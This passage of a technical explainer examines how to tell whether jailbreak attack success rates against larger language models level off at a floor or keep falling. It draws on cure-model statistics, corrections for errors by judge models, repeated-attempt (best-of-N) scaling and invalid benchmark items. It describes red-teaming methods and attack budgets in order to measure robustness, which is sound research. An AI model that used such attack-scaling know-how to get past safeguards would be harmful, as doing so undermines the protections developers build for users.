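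Their statistic is the estimated rate of relapse at the end of the study. The analyst chooses a horizon H, a time after which relapses are practically impossible, and assumes that the relapse rate never rises late in the study. If a fraction ε or more of the uncured relapse between the study's end L and the horizon, the relapse rate at L must be at least

ε·(1 − π)/(H − L)

An estimated rate clearly below this value is evidence that follow-up is sufficient. Statisticians determine how far below the rate must be by resampling from a smoothed version of the data.

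Yuen and Musta tried the tests on data from just under 300 breast cancer patients, none of whom had a recorded relapse or death after month 80. They cut the data off at earlier dates to see when each test would have found follow-up sufficient. The table gives the p-values, with ε = 1% and a 20-year horizon for their own test.

| Data cut off at month | Original Maller-Zhou test (null: too short) | Q test (null: too short) | Yuen and Musta (null: too short) | Xie and colleagues (null: sufficient) |
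|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0.002 | 0.134 | 0.538 | 0.089 |
| 110 | <0.001 | 0.002 | 0.588 | 0.106 |
| 130 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.144 | 0.167 |
| 150 | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.007 | 0.303 |

The original test accepts the plateau when it is ten months long, but Yuen and Musta's test accepts it only at about 70 months. The test by Xie and colleagues starts from the assumption that follow-up is sufficient and does not reject it at any cut-off.

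In a second data set, of 1,233 patients followed for up to 347 months, the last death from breast cancer came in month 341. With ε = 2.5%, the p-value was 0.007 for a horizon of 360 months and 0.931 for one of 480 months. The later horizon makes H − L ten times longer and the required relapse rate ten times lower. The conclusion therefore depended on a medical judgement about deaths after 30 years, which the data could not be used to test because follow-up ended before then.

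In simulations with 250 to 1,000 patients, the new test generally kept the rate of false findings of sufficient follow-up closer to 5% than the older tests did. The rate still exceeded 5% in some settings. In one setting with 500 patients, it did so once the study was long enough to include 97.5% of relapses, which is less than the required 99%. Using a later horizon corrected this. All the tests performed badly when the sample was small and few patients were uncured.

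### Checking whether a cure model is appropriate

Mudunkotuwa and colleagues recommend asking clinicians whether a cure is plausible, then looking for a plateau, and only then using statistical tests. One of their quantitative checks, RECeUS, uses AIC to compare formulas with and without a cure fraction. If a cure formula has the lowest AIC, its estimated cure fraction must exceed 2.5%, and the share of uncured patients still free of relapse must be less than 5% of the share of all patients still free of relapse.

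For the 261 leukaemia patients, the best formula was a Weibull curve (a flexible generalisation of exponential decay) with a cure fraction of 32%. This fit implies that only 0.2% of the uncured patients were still event-free at the end, which gives a ratio of 0.6%.

The AIC comparison includes the log-logistic survival curve, which is familiar from attack curves as a straight line on the logit scale against ln t. Adding a cure fraction turns it into the logit line with a floor. The AIC was 610.1 without a cure fraction and 590.5 with one, a difference of nearly 20 units in favour of a floor. The Weibull cure formula did slightly better, at 588.8. This is strong evidence against the four cure-free formulas tested, but none of them was a mixture of fast and slow relapses.

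The check can be fragile in small samples. In a study of 48 transplant patients with at most 1.6 years of follow-up, the full data gave little support for a cure model. When the researchers cut the data off at one year, the conclusion reversed. They suspected that reporting became less reliable after the first year, when active monitoring ended.

### Estimating how much more follow-up is needed

Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026), in *A Parametric Framework for Assessing and Estimating Sufficient Follow-up Time*, fit a Weibull cure model and test whether the Kaplan-Meier plateau lies above the fitted cure fraction. Their null hypothesis is that follow-up is sufficient. They then calculate when the fitted curve will come within a tolerance δ of its floor. With Weibull shape a and scale b, the answer is

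t = b·[−ln(δ/(1 − π))]^(1/a)

An equivalent criterion sets the tolerance as a fraction of the uncured, ε = δ/(1 − π).

They applied this to 30,743 prostate cancer patients followed for up to 6.9 years. The survival curve's plateau was 82.6%, the fitted cure fraction was 76.9%, and the test rejected the hypothesis that follow-up was sufficient (p = 0.035). The curve would take 8.8 years to come within five percentage points of the floor and 16.9 years to come within one.

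The simulations give reasons for caution. With the Weibull shape and scale known, the test detected short follow-up in 64% to 77% of studies with 100 patients when about 21% of the uncured had yet to relapse. But the researchers simulated no case in which follow-up was sufficient by the classical definition, so the false positive rate is unknown. When they estimated all the parameters from 100 patients, 75% of them cured, their estimates of the time at which 1% of the uncured had yet to relapse averaged 10.3 in the shortest studies, with a standard deviation of 36.5, compared with a true value of 4.2. The researchers also warn that a wrong formula may distort any estimate beyond the observed times.

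### Applying these methods to attack curves

Treating "the range is too short" as the null hypothesis makes sense for attack curves too. An analyst who claims a floor would then have to show that the curve has nearly finished falling. The opposite null hypothesis would be too lenient, because a study with few model sizes would rarely have the power to reject it.

A power law never finishes decaying, so every range of model sizes would be too short under the classical definition of sufficient follow-up, which requires a point at which the decay is complete. A practical definition requires the decaying part at the largest model to be at most a tolerance δ, so that model's relative size must be at least (A/δ)^(1/α). The table compares this with the prostate cancer fit, using A = 0.4 as in the running example.

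| Distance from the floor | Prostate cancer, years | Relative size, α = 0.5 | Relative size, α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 5.1 | 16 | 256 |
| 5 points | 8.8 | 64 | 4,096 |
| 1 point | 16.9 | 1,600 | 2.6 million |
| 0.5 points | 20.2 | 6,400 | 41 million |

Halving the tolerance from 1 point to 0.5 requires 20% more time under the Weibull fit, and a model 4 or 16 times as large under the power laws. Waiting a few more years is often realistic for a cancer registry, but extending an attack curve to a model that much larger may not be feasible.

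The analyst must also show that the tolerance holds for every floor consistent with the data. In the running example's study over two decades, the interval for the floor includes zero, so the 6% measured at the largest model might still decay to zero. For any tolerance below six points, the analyst therefore cannot reject the null hypothesis that the range is too short.

Yuen and Musta's idea of a horizon may be more useful, because it doesn't require a power law. In the running example, the success rate falls by 0.9 points, from 3.3% at x = 1,000 to 2.4% at x = 10,000. If each tenfold increase in model size lowers the rate by no more than the previous one did, the rate at x = 100,000 must be at least 1.5%. This bound doesn't determine the floor, but it may be enough for a developer who has no plans to build a model larger than that.

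When an attack success curve averages over different kinds of prompts, each kind needs its own check. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in cure models with categorical covariates* (2025) points out that follow-up can be sufficient for patients as a whole without being sufficient in every subgroup. Likewise, the average curve could look flat while success on one small category of harmful requests was still falling.

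The biggest obstacle is the number of independent observations. The medical tests assume that each patient contributes an independent relapse time. An attack study may use thousands of prompts, but it tests them all on the same few models. It can therefore show only that a prompt stopped working somewhere between two model sizes, and the prompt may work again on a larger model. An analyst who treated prompts as independent patients would also leave out run-to-run noise, and could conclude much too easily that the range of model sizes was sufficient.

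## Can errors in measurement create or hide a floor?

A judge that mistakes some failed attacks for successes can make an attack success curve level off while the true rate is still falling to zero. Suppose the judge counts a share f of failures as successes and detects a share s of the true successes. If the true success rate is p, the measured rate m is

m = s·p + f·(1 − p) = f + (s − f)·p

As p falls to zero, m approaches f. If p is a pure power law, A·N^(−α), the measured rate is f + (s − f)·A·N^(−α), which is an offset power law with a floor of f. Because this formula is the right one for the measurements, testing more model sizes over a longer range would only make the floor look more certain. Testing larger models can expose a false floor when it comes from fitting the wrong formula.

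The table uses the running example without its floor, p = 0.4·x^(−0.5), and a judge with f = 2% and s = 90%.

| Relative size x | True rate | Measured rate | Share of judged successes that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 37.2% | 97% |
| 10 | 12.6% | 13.1% | 87% |
| 100 | 4.0% | 5.5% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.40% | 2.4% | 15% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.04% | 2.0% | 2% |

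If the true curve also has a floor E, the measured floor is f + (s − f)·E. With this judge, a true floor of 2% would appear as 3.8%. The true floor is structurally non-identifiable from the curve alone, because even perfectly precise measurements would not reveal how much of the 3.8% comes from the judge. The judge's errors do not change the exponent as long as f and s are the same for every model.

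### Correcting the measured rate

Solving the formula for p gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

p = (m − f)/(s − f)

At x = 10,000 this is (2.35% − 2%)/0.88, which gives the true rate of 0.4%. The difficulty is that f and s are themselves estimates, based on responses that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected rate:

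[m(1 − m)/n + (1 − p)²·f(1 − f)/n₀ + p²·s(1 − s)/n₁] / (s − f)²

Here n is the number of test prompts, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of failures and successes that people have labelled. Near a floor p is small, so the term for s is almost zero and the precision depends mainly on the number of labelled failures. With 10,000 test prompts and 500 labelled failures, the corrected rate at x = 10,000 is 0.4% with a standard error of 0.73 percentage points. Unlimited test prompts would reduce the standard error only to 0.71 points. Reducing it to 0.2 points would take about 6,300 labelled failures.

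Very small label sets can make the correction useless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) studies recommendation systems that suggest items missing from a catalogue. On one data set, it used only three labels to estimate one of the judge's error rates, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero.

The correction also requires f and s to be the same on the labelled responses as on the test responses. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that using one set of labels for several models assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rate on all of them. For an attack success curve, the judge's error rate would have to be the same at every model size.

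### How many responses to check by hand

An analyst can bound f directly by running the judge on responses that people have already labelled as failures. If the judge gets all n₀ of them right, the 95% upper bound on f is the value at which (1 − f)^n₀ = 0.05. Showing that f is below 1% then takes 299 failures, below 0.5% takes 598, and below 0.1% takes 2,995. If the judge makes one mistake, showing that f is below 1% takes 473. If f is about 2%, estimating it to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 failures.

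When almost every attack fails, f can be estimated with less labelling by reading only the responses that the judge marks as successes. Against the model at x = 10,000, the judge in the example would report about 235 successes in 10,000 prompts, of which 36 would be real and 199 false. Reading those 235 responses gives an estimate of f with a standard error of 0.14 percentage points, about the same as labelling all 10,000.

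This doesn't find the successes that the judge missed. In the example, the judge missed four among 9,765 judged failures. If the analyst checks 300 judged failures and finds no successes, up to 1% of the judged failures could still be successes, and the true rate could be as high as 1.3%. Checking about 3,000 and finding none would lower the upper limit on the true rate to about 0.5%. An analyst who wants to claim that success falls to zero therefore has to check many more responses than one who only wants to rule out a false floor.

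*Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, checked equal numbers of judged successes and judged failures by hand. The judge used for the final results agreed with the hand check 98% of the time, and every disagreement was a failed attack the judge had counted as a success. These errors made up 2% of the whole sample, and therefore about 4% of the judged successes. That share would be larger for more resistant models, as in the last column of the table.

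No correction can help if the judge reports no successes. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated judge flagged nothing in one batch of conversations from a commercial AI agent. The corrected defect rate was zero or less, although people had confirmed 23 defects.

### Judge errors on attack benchmarks

*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) compared several judges with human labels on two sets of responses to jailbreaks, StrongREJECT (1,361 responses) and HarmBench (596). The paper's counts give these values of f and s.

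| Judge | f, StrongREJECT | s, StrongREJECT | f, HarmBench | s, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B, yes/no question | 0.6% | 3% | 1.1% | 1% |
| Ministral 3 8B, yes/no question | 0.7% | 7% | 1.9% | 3% |
| Gemma 4 12B, yes/no question | 9.8% | 56% | 18% | 59% |
| Gemma 4 12B, reconstruction game | 8.9% | 70% | 7.1% | 71% |
| Matching of refusal phrases | 67% | 96% | 44% | 90% |

Davis and colleagues propose a method called the reconstruction game. A model guesses the request from the response alone, and the attack counts as a success if the guess matches the real request better than a set of decoys does.

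Qwen and Ministral have a low f mainly because they hardly ever report a success. For Qwen on HarmBench, s − f is about 0.2 percentage points, so the correction would multiply any error in the measured rate by several hundred. The judges that detect most successes have an f between 7% and 67%, far above the floors of 1% or 2% that might matter to a developer.

These are small models, and a stronger judge may do better. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) compared GPT-4o's labels with human labels on 300 answers to harmful prompts in ten languages. People labeled 136 answers unsafe and GPT-4o labeled 150 unsafe, which the paper describes as closely consistent. But GPT-4o must have labeled at least 14 of the 164 safe answers unsafe, so f was at least 8.5%. That hardly matters when about half of the attacks succeed,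 but if the true rate were 2%, false positives would outnumber real successes.

The type of failure also affects f. On another set of responses, Davis and colleagues found that refusal-phrase matching counted all 34 incoherent answers as successes, but only 2 of 34 generic refusals. Gemma, asked a yes/no question, counted none of the incoherent answers as successes, but 13 of the refusals. Suppose small models tend to fail by giving incoherent answers and large ones by refusing. With phrase matching, f would fall as models grow, and the measured success rate could decline even if the true rate stayed constant. With Gemma as the judge, f would rise, which could flatten the measured curve even if the true rate was falling. The only remedy is to label responses from models of every size.

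Repeated attempts make false successes more common, because one mistake by the judge is enough to count a prompt as broken. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a judge with f = 1% would report success on 39.5% of prompts after 50 failed attempts on each, if its errors were independent. With f = 2%, the false floor would be 18% for ten attempts and 87% for 100.

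They also tested this on Llama 2 7B, sending it 50 harmful requests without any jailbreak and sampling 100 answers to each. With one answer per request, the success rate was 0% under all three of their judges. With 100 answers, it was 100% under phrase matching, 80% under a trained classifier, and 50% under a Qwen3 model with a scoring guide. An informal reading of the answers put the true figure at about 42%. So most of the increase under the best judge was probably real, while more than half of the increase under phrase matching was not.

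In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, a 2026 audit, people labelled 6,642 responses that an automated judge had counted as successful attacks. The researchers then multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of judged successes that were real. In one comparison, this moved an attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per request from first place to last. This correction would not remove a false floor if the analyst used one share for all model sizes. Multiplying every rate by 65%, for example, would lower a false floor of 2% to 1.3%. The analyst has to measure the share separately at each size, because it falls as attacks become less successful.

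The audit's main finding, that other judges do little better than chance, comes from these same responses. All of them had already passed one judge, so they are harder to classify than a typical set, and the finding doesn't give a value of f for ordinary use.

### A plateau partly made by the test images

The best-documented case of a benchmark contributing to its own floor is the CIFAR10 study by Bartoldson and colleagues. They modelled the loss L of a classifier under attack as

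L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The training images came from image generators, so E and B also depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones.

The base fit drew on 40 training runs with images from one generator. The runs combined eight model sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, with five data sets of 5 to 100 million images. The researchers left out the 12 runs that paired models under 100 million parameters with more than 10 million images. Including them changed E only from 0.48 to 0.49. The other fitted values were A = 6.69, α = 0.24, B = 9.89 and β = 0.23. A second formula, which treats image quality differently, gave E = 0.52.

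To turn loss into accuracy, they fitted a straight line to their trained models:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496·L

A loss of 0.48 corresponds to 89.8% accuracy under attack, and a loss of 0.52 to 86.8%. These limits assume unlimited training images of perfect quality. For one of the best generators available, the fitted limit was about 0.56, which corresponds to 84% accuracy.

The plateau is extrapolated far beyond the data. The best model reached 73.71% accuracy with a little over 10^21 operations of training compute, and matching human performance would take an estimated 10^30. The line reaches 100% accuracy at a loss of 0.34, so the floor on attack success depends on a difference of only 0.14 between that loss and the fitted E.

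They also fitted a pure power law in training compute, which has no floor. For the generator just mentioned, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10^25 operations, roughly 7,000 times the compute of the best model. The two formulas with a floor predict 0.61 and 0.63 at that point and never go below about 0.55. The training runs alone therefore don't settle whether the loss has a floor or keeps decaying slowly.

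In this study, unlike the others, the researchers also looked at the images. The attack had fooled their best model on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions and rated their confidence in each answer as low or high. The three people then labelled the originals. On average, the people classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly. Each person's accuracy was at least 21% lower on the attacked images than on the originals.

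The researchers assumed that people would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, as the model had. On that assumption, average accuracy is 90.46% for humans and 85.31% for GPT-4. They counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one person chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the model, for example because the attack had given a cat the features of a bird. Without the invalid images, human accuracy rises to 96.46% and the model's to 79.49%.

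This is good evidence that the attack can change what an image shows, and that some of the measured attack successes are not mistakes by the model. The 727 images make up 7.3% of the test set, so they could account for most of a 10% floor.

The evidence for a precise figure is much weaker. Removing images that people got wrong was bound to raise human accuracy, so the rise to 96.46% doesn't independently confirm that those images were invalid. People also misclassified at least a tenth of the 2,629 images before the attack, so the attack didn't cause all of their errors. Nobody checked the other 7,371 images, some of which may also be invalid.

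Three raters from one research team cannot show how much people in general vary. They knew the data set and knew that the images had been attacked, which may have made them better or worse than other people at recognising the images. The images were also made to fool one particular model. Attacking a more robust model would produce different images, and the share of invalid ones might be higher or lower. The close match between the human figure and the fitted plateau could therefore be partly a coincidence.

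Bartoldson and colleagues proposed removing invalid images from the benchmark, but researchers still use the full test set. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), which studies a different kind of pixel change, starts from all 10,000 images. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports accuracy under the same attack and limit on pixel changes as the 2024 study. Even a classifier that makes no real mistakes probably still can't achieve an attack success rate of zero on this benchmark.

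Jailbreak tests can have invalid items too. One of the 50 requests Nguyen and colleagues used is for a video game that glorifies war and violence against civilians. If a developer allows violent fiction, its models may answer that request at every size, and counting any compliance as a success would then produce a measured floor of at least 2%.

### Attacks and filters that hide a floor

The opposite error is to conclude that attack success is falling to zero when only one attack is becoming obsolete. Developers can train new models on published attacks, so the success rate of a fixed set of prompts may fall to zero even if a newer attack would still work. In Anthropic's coding scenarios, for example, Claude Opus 5 resisted the older automated attacker far better than it resisted the newer one.

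A current attack can also look weak if it has too little compute. When Nguyen and colleagues ran a prompt-rewriting attack on the model Vicuna 7B, it succeeded on 16% of requests with one search per request and 64% with five separate searches. If larger models need longer searches, success will fall faster as models grow under a small fixed compute budget than under a larger one.

Filtering the test set can remove the prompts that make up the floor. The audit of judge errors proposes a benchmark of the 41 requests out of 100 that judges scored most accurately, which makes the judging more reliable. But suppose two of the 100 requests succeed against every model, for a floor of 2%. Even choosing 41 at random would leave both out 35% of the time, and the floor would disappear. If the persistent successes are the hardest to judge, the filter is more likely to remove them.

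Robustness studies often test each model only on the items it handles correctly without an attack, so different models may be tested on different items. In the ℓ1 study, this left between 8,174 and 9,006 images per model. A larger model usually gets more items right, and the extra ones are probably borderline cases that an attack can easily flip. Including them raises the larger model's attack success rate and can flatten the curve. Testing all sizes only on the items that every model gets right would avoid this, but it would also remove the hardest items, so it is worth reporting the results both ways.

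### Changing the attack along the curve

If an attack's success rate rises by the same factor at every model size, the curve moves up on log-log axes without changing shape. If that factor itself grows by a constant multiple with each tenfold increase in size, a straight curve stays straight but falls more slowly. A change that affects only some sizes bends the curve.

The earlier curve without a floor has true rates of 40%, 12.6% and 4% at x = 1, 10 and 100. If the attacker makes two independent attempts per prompt against the largest model and one against the others, the largest model's measured rate rises to 7.8%. The three-point formula then gives a floor of 6.8%, although the single-attempt rate is falling to zero.

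A weaker attack on the largest model can hide a real floor. In the running example, which has a true floor of 2%, the bend over two decades disappears if the attack works 15% less often on the largest model than it should. That could happen if the researchers tuned the attack on small models, or if they stopped the search early on the largest one to save compute.

Researchers who want to use a newer attack partway through a study can avoid the problem by running both attacks on all the models. This gives two complete curves, each with its own possible floor. If the older models are no longer available, the results from before and after the change belong on separate curves, even though each curve will cover a shorter range.

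## What evidence besides a longer curve bears on a floor?

Extending an attack success curve means training larger models, which many studies can't afford. But results from the models already tested can also bear on whether the curve has a floor, if they include which prompts succeed and how often each one does, not just the average success rate.

### Which prompts make up the average

Suppose an attack on a test set of ten prompts succeeds 10% of the time against the largest model. The attack may always succeed on one prompt and never on the other nine, or it may have the same 10% chance on all ten.

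| | One prompt always succeeds | All ten have a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate for one attempt | 10% | 10% |
| At least one success in 5 attempts | 10% | 41% |
| Success on all 5 attempts | 10% | 0.001% |
| Successes in 20 attempts per prompt | 20 for one prompt, 0 for nine | About 2 for each prompt |

*The Great Pretender* (2026), which studies how reliably jailbreaks work when repeated, uses the measure in the third row. If a prompt succeeds with probability q on each attempt, the rate of success on all k attempts is the average of q^k over the prompts. As k grows, q^k approaches zero for every prompt with q below 1, so the average approaches the share of prompts that always succeed.

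Either pattern could be a floor, because a floor is the average of the values that the prompts' chances of success approach as models grow. But a floor made of a few permanent prompts is much easier to investigate. Suppose the 2% floor in the running example consists of 10 prompts out of 500 that always succeed, and the other 490 share one chance of success that falls as a power law. If each prompt is tried once against the model at x = 100, about 30 succeed. When those 30 are repeated 20 times each, for 600 attempts in total, the 10 permanent prompts succeed all 20 times and the others succeed about once on average. Without the 10 permanent prompts, the success rates at x = 1, 10 and 100 are 40.8%, 12.9% and 4.1%, which lie on a straight line on log-log axes.

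The analyst should pick the persistent prompts using one set of attempts and measure them using another, because some prompts will look persistent by chance. For example, Chang and colleagues selected the most effective tenth of their prompts using half of the responses and scored them on the other half.

A prompt that has succeeded on every attempt so far may still have a falling success rate. Suppose its odds of success are 100,000 to 1 at model size x = 1 and fall tenfold with each tenfold increase in x. At x = 100 it succeeds 99.9% of the time, so ten such prompts would show no failures in a total of 200 attempts about 82% of the time. The success rate would then fall to 50% at x = 100,000 and 1% at x = 10 million. More attempts on each prompt could reveal the decline early. With 1,000 attempts per prompt at each model size, the expected total number of failures across the ten prompts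 rises from one at x = 10 to ten at x = 100.

### Following the same prompts across model sizes

Suppose the success rate on ten prompts falls from 40% to 20% to 10% over three model sizes. If prompts A to D succeed against the smallest model, A and B against the next, and only A against the largest, then A may keep succeeding against larger models and produce a floor. If instead A to D succeed against the smallest, E and F against the next, and G against the largest, no prompt succeeds against more than one model. A floor would then require larger models to keep developing new weaknesses.

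To interpret such changes, an analyst needs to know how much the set of vulnerable prompts differs between models of the same size. Chang and colleagues called a prompt reliably vulnerable if the model failed to refuse it at least nine times in ten. When they repeated only the safety training with a new seed, 75.0% of these prompts stayed reliably vulnerable. With a new pretraining run on the same data, 60.9% did. So about four in ten prompts can stop being reliably vulnerable with no change in scale, at least in models of one billion parameters.

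*Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime* (2026) makes a similar comparison for ordinary errors in neural networks with 22,000 to 4.7 million parameters. It measures overlap as the number of errors two networks share, divided by the number made by at least one of them. The overlap was 0.70 between differently seeded networks of the smallest size and 0.35 between the smallest and largest networks. Neighbouring sizes overlapped by 0.65 to 0.72, so one step in size changed the errors about as much as a new seed. Part of the drop to 0.35 is unavoidable, because a network with fewer errors can't overlap fully with one that has more. A better measure for identifying a floor is the share of the largest model's failures that the smaller models also have.

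Shared failures do not have to be permanent, however. A prompt that breaks two models of neighbouring sizes may be harder for both to resist. Ignatov once estimated floors from how often two models fail on the same items, assuming that models fail independently once an item's difficulty is fixed. In his later data, two models failed together 57% more often than this assumption predicts, and he abandoned the method.

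*Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026) uses a stricter definition of persistence for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Performance must be low at high compute, must have changed little both overall and late in the range, and must have a small fitted slope. A core of persistent errors remained under this definition. The difficulties at high compute were also stable across two separate halves of the model configurations. The researchers do not extrapolate the result to configurations outside the tested range, and the same caution applies to persistent jailbreaks.

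### What repeated attempts reveal

If attempts are independent, the share of prompts that remain unbroken after k attempts is

F(k) = average of (1 − q)^k over the prompts

A single value of F(k) leaves the spread of q almost undetermined. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment without jailbreaks, about 42% of requests succeeded at least once in 100 attempts. That would happen if every request had a 0.54% chance of success per attempt, or if 42% of the requests were fairly easy to break and the rest were impossible. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the 42% is not an estimate of the chance per attempt.

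The shape of the whole curve is more informative. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved that F(k) falls as a power law when the density of prompts near q = 0 is itself a power law, and, under mild conditions, only then. If the density is C·q^(b−1), then for large k

F(k) ≈ C·Γ(b)·k^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-integers. After k attempts, most of the unbroken prompts have a q of around 1/k or less, so the speed at which F(k) falls depends on how many such prompts there are. A small b means that many prompts are almost, but not quite, impossible to break.

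Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on attack data for 159 harmful requests. The attack's failure rate on each request fell exponentially with the number of attempts, while the average over requests followed a power law for most models. Llama 3 8B was the exception because the attack broke every request within the allowed number of attempts, so there were no very resistant requests to slow the average's decline.

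The polynomial and exponential regimes that Halder and colleagues describe have a similar explanation. The attack's failure rate falls polynomially if its chance of success is arbitrarily close to zero on some prompts, and exponentially if that chance is above some positive minimum on every prompt.

If a share w of the prompts has q = 0, F(k) can never fall below w, so attack success has a ceiling of 1 − w. Finding this ceiling again requires telling a floor from slow decay, now with attempts on the horizontal axis. Zero successes in 100 attempts on a prompt only puts a 95% upper limit of 3% on its q, and zero in 10,000 lowers the limit to 0.03%.

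### SABER and the prompts that never succeed

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* introduces a forecasting method called SABER. It assumes that q follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose density is proportional to q^(a−1)·(1 − q)^(b−1). For large k, the predicted attack success rate is

1 − [Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)]·k^(−a)

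so the parameter a sets how quickly the remaining prompts break. The researchers estimate a and b by maximum likelihood from the number of successes on each prompt. Their most accurate version starts from the measured success rate at n attempts and uses only a to extrapolate:

1 − (1 − success rate at n)·(n/k)^a

They tested SABER on the same 159 requests with all 12 combinations of three attacks, two target models and two judges. For each combination, they ran 10,000 attempts per request and applied SABER to a random 100 of them to predict the success rate at 1,000 attempts. Its mean absolute error was the 1.66 percentage points mentioned earlier, compared with 12.04 for the baseline method. With 50 attempts per request, SABER's error was 2.3 points, and with 200 it was 1.3.

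The baseline treats each request's observed success rate as its true q, so a request with no successes in 100 attempts counts as unbreakable. It never forecast above the true rate, and in one case predicted 77% when the true rate was 93%. Much of this error came from treating requests that rarely succeed as requests that never do, which creates a false ceiling.

SABER assumes the opposite. A Beta distribution gives zero probability to q being exactly zero, so the predicted success rate always approaches 100%. An appendix adds a group of unbreakable prompts with share w, which changes the limit to 1 − w. The plain Beta passed the goodness-of-fit tests in 9 of the 12 combinations. The researchers attribute the other three results partly to an excess of requests near 0% or 100%.

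The extra parameter lets the formula represent a ceiling, but the data may not determine it. Suppose 5% of prompts have a one-in-a-million chance of success per attempt. After 10,000 attempts on each, 99% of these prompts would have no successes and would look unbreakable, though nearly all would succeed within ten million attempts.

*Escaping Alignment* replaces the Beta with a roughly log-normal distribution of q, which also contains no unbreakable prompts. The fit treats prompts without a success as censored, like patients who have not relapsed by the end of a trial. Leaving them out would have raised the estimated typical chance of success against one Llama model from about 6% to 13%. With stricter judging, up to 43 of 400 prompts survived all 10,000 attempts. Yet the log-normal formula, fitted to a separate experiment with 100 randomly altered versions of each prompt and 300 responses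 to each version, predicted the unbroken share at up to 10,000 attempts to within a factor of about 1.2. The Beta formula was off by factors of up to 1.9. Since a distribution without unbreakable prompts predicted the unbroken share this closely, the 43 survivors are weak evidence for a ceiling.

The same paper's fits for two Qwen2.5 models show that similar average success rates can come from very different spreads across prompts. The average chance of success is about 5% for both, but the median is 4.6% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 1.2% for the 7-billion-parameter one. The easiest 2.5% of prompts have a chance above about 14% against the smaller model and 39% against the larger one. The researchers set the attack's strength separately for each model, so these differences don't show the effect of model size. A floor is most likely to come from the easiest prompts, so an analyst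 should check whether success rates on those prompts, as well as the median, fall as models get larger.

### Do the floors agree across axes and budgets?

A floor that is a property of the task should not depend on which resource is on the horizontal axis, but a fitted floor can. Ignatov's ImageNet fits gave floors of 8.5%, 11.2% and 12.4% on three axes. The 90% intervals for the two latency axes overlapped, but the interval for parameter count overlapped neither.

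Disagreement can mean that the formula is wrong or that the axes lead to different limits. For example, making a model larger with a fixed amount of defence training may not lead to the same limit as adding defence training to a model of fixed size.

Floors fitted on different axes can also agree automatically. If compute is proportional to the square of model size, an offset power law in model size is also an offset power law in compute, with half the exponent and the same floor. The check is informative only if the axes are not simple powers of each other. Every fit also uses the same measured success rates, so the fits share their errors. The analyst should resample the models or prompts, refit on all axes each time, and examine the differences between the floors.

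A similar check is possible across attack budgets, although the floors do not have to be equal. Let E₁ be the floor for single attempts and E_k the floor for k attempts. Whatever the spread of q, if the attempts are independent,

E₁ ≤ E_k ≤ 1 − (1 − E₁)^k

If the floor for a single attempt is 2%, the floor for ten attempts must lie between 2% and 18%. It is 2% if the same prompts always succeed, and 18% if every prompt has the same 2% chance on each attempt. If the fitted floors were 2% for one attempt and 30% for ten, both with narrow intervals, noise would not account for the inconsistency, and at least one fit would have to be wrong.

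The analyst can calculate the success rate at every smaller budget from one set of repeated attempts. If a prompt succeeded c times in n attempts, the chance that a random k of them all failed is the number of ways to choose k of the n − c failures, divided by the number of ways to choose k of the n attempts. With one success in 20 attempts, a random ten include the success half of the time.

Larger attempt budgets can also make a very low floor measurable. A floor of 5% at 100 attempts implies a single-attempt floor of at least 0.05%, which would otherwise take a very large test set to detect. But attack success on small models may be near 100% at that budget, where an offset power law doesn't apply, and the judge's false positives accumulate with every attempt.

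### Forecasts registered before the next model

If an analyst chooses a formula after seeing the largest model's result, the fit is no longer an independent test. Chang and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing each prediction and the rule for interpreting the result before running the experiment. A study of floors could do the same by publishing both formulas' forecasts before anyone attacks the next model.

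The forecasts also have to be far enough apart to tell which is right. In the running example, suppose the first three models give exactly their true rates. The last two columns of the table show the difference between the logarithms of the two forecasts, divided by its standard error, which includes sampling noise in all four models and 10% run-to-run noise.

| Next model's relative size | Pure power law | Offset power law | Gap in standard errors, 500 prompts per model | Gap in standard errors, 5,000 prompts per model |
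|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.2% | 3.3% | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.8% | 2.4% | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| 100,000 | 0.3% | 2.1% | 3.2 | 5.5 |

With 500 prompts, the gap would exceed two standard errors only if the next model were about 10,000 times the size of the smallest. A result at x = 1,000 could easily favour the wrong formula.

The analyst also has to register a minimum value for the floor, such as 1%, because otherwise almost any low result would be compatible with the offset power law. The analyst has to fix the attack, budget, judge and prompt set as well.

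Prompt-level data allow a more specific forecast, because the analyst can list the prompts that should still succeed. If the floor consists of ten permanent prompts, all ten should work against the next model. If the model's size made no difference but its pretraining run did, the results of Chang and colleagues suggest that about six would still work reliably. A second training run at the old size would show how many of the ten still work when only the run changes.

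### Pooling tasks that may share a floor

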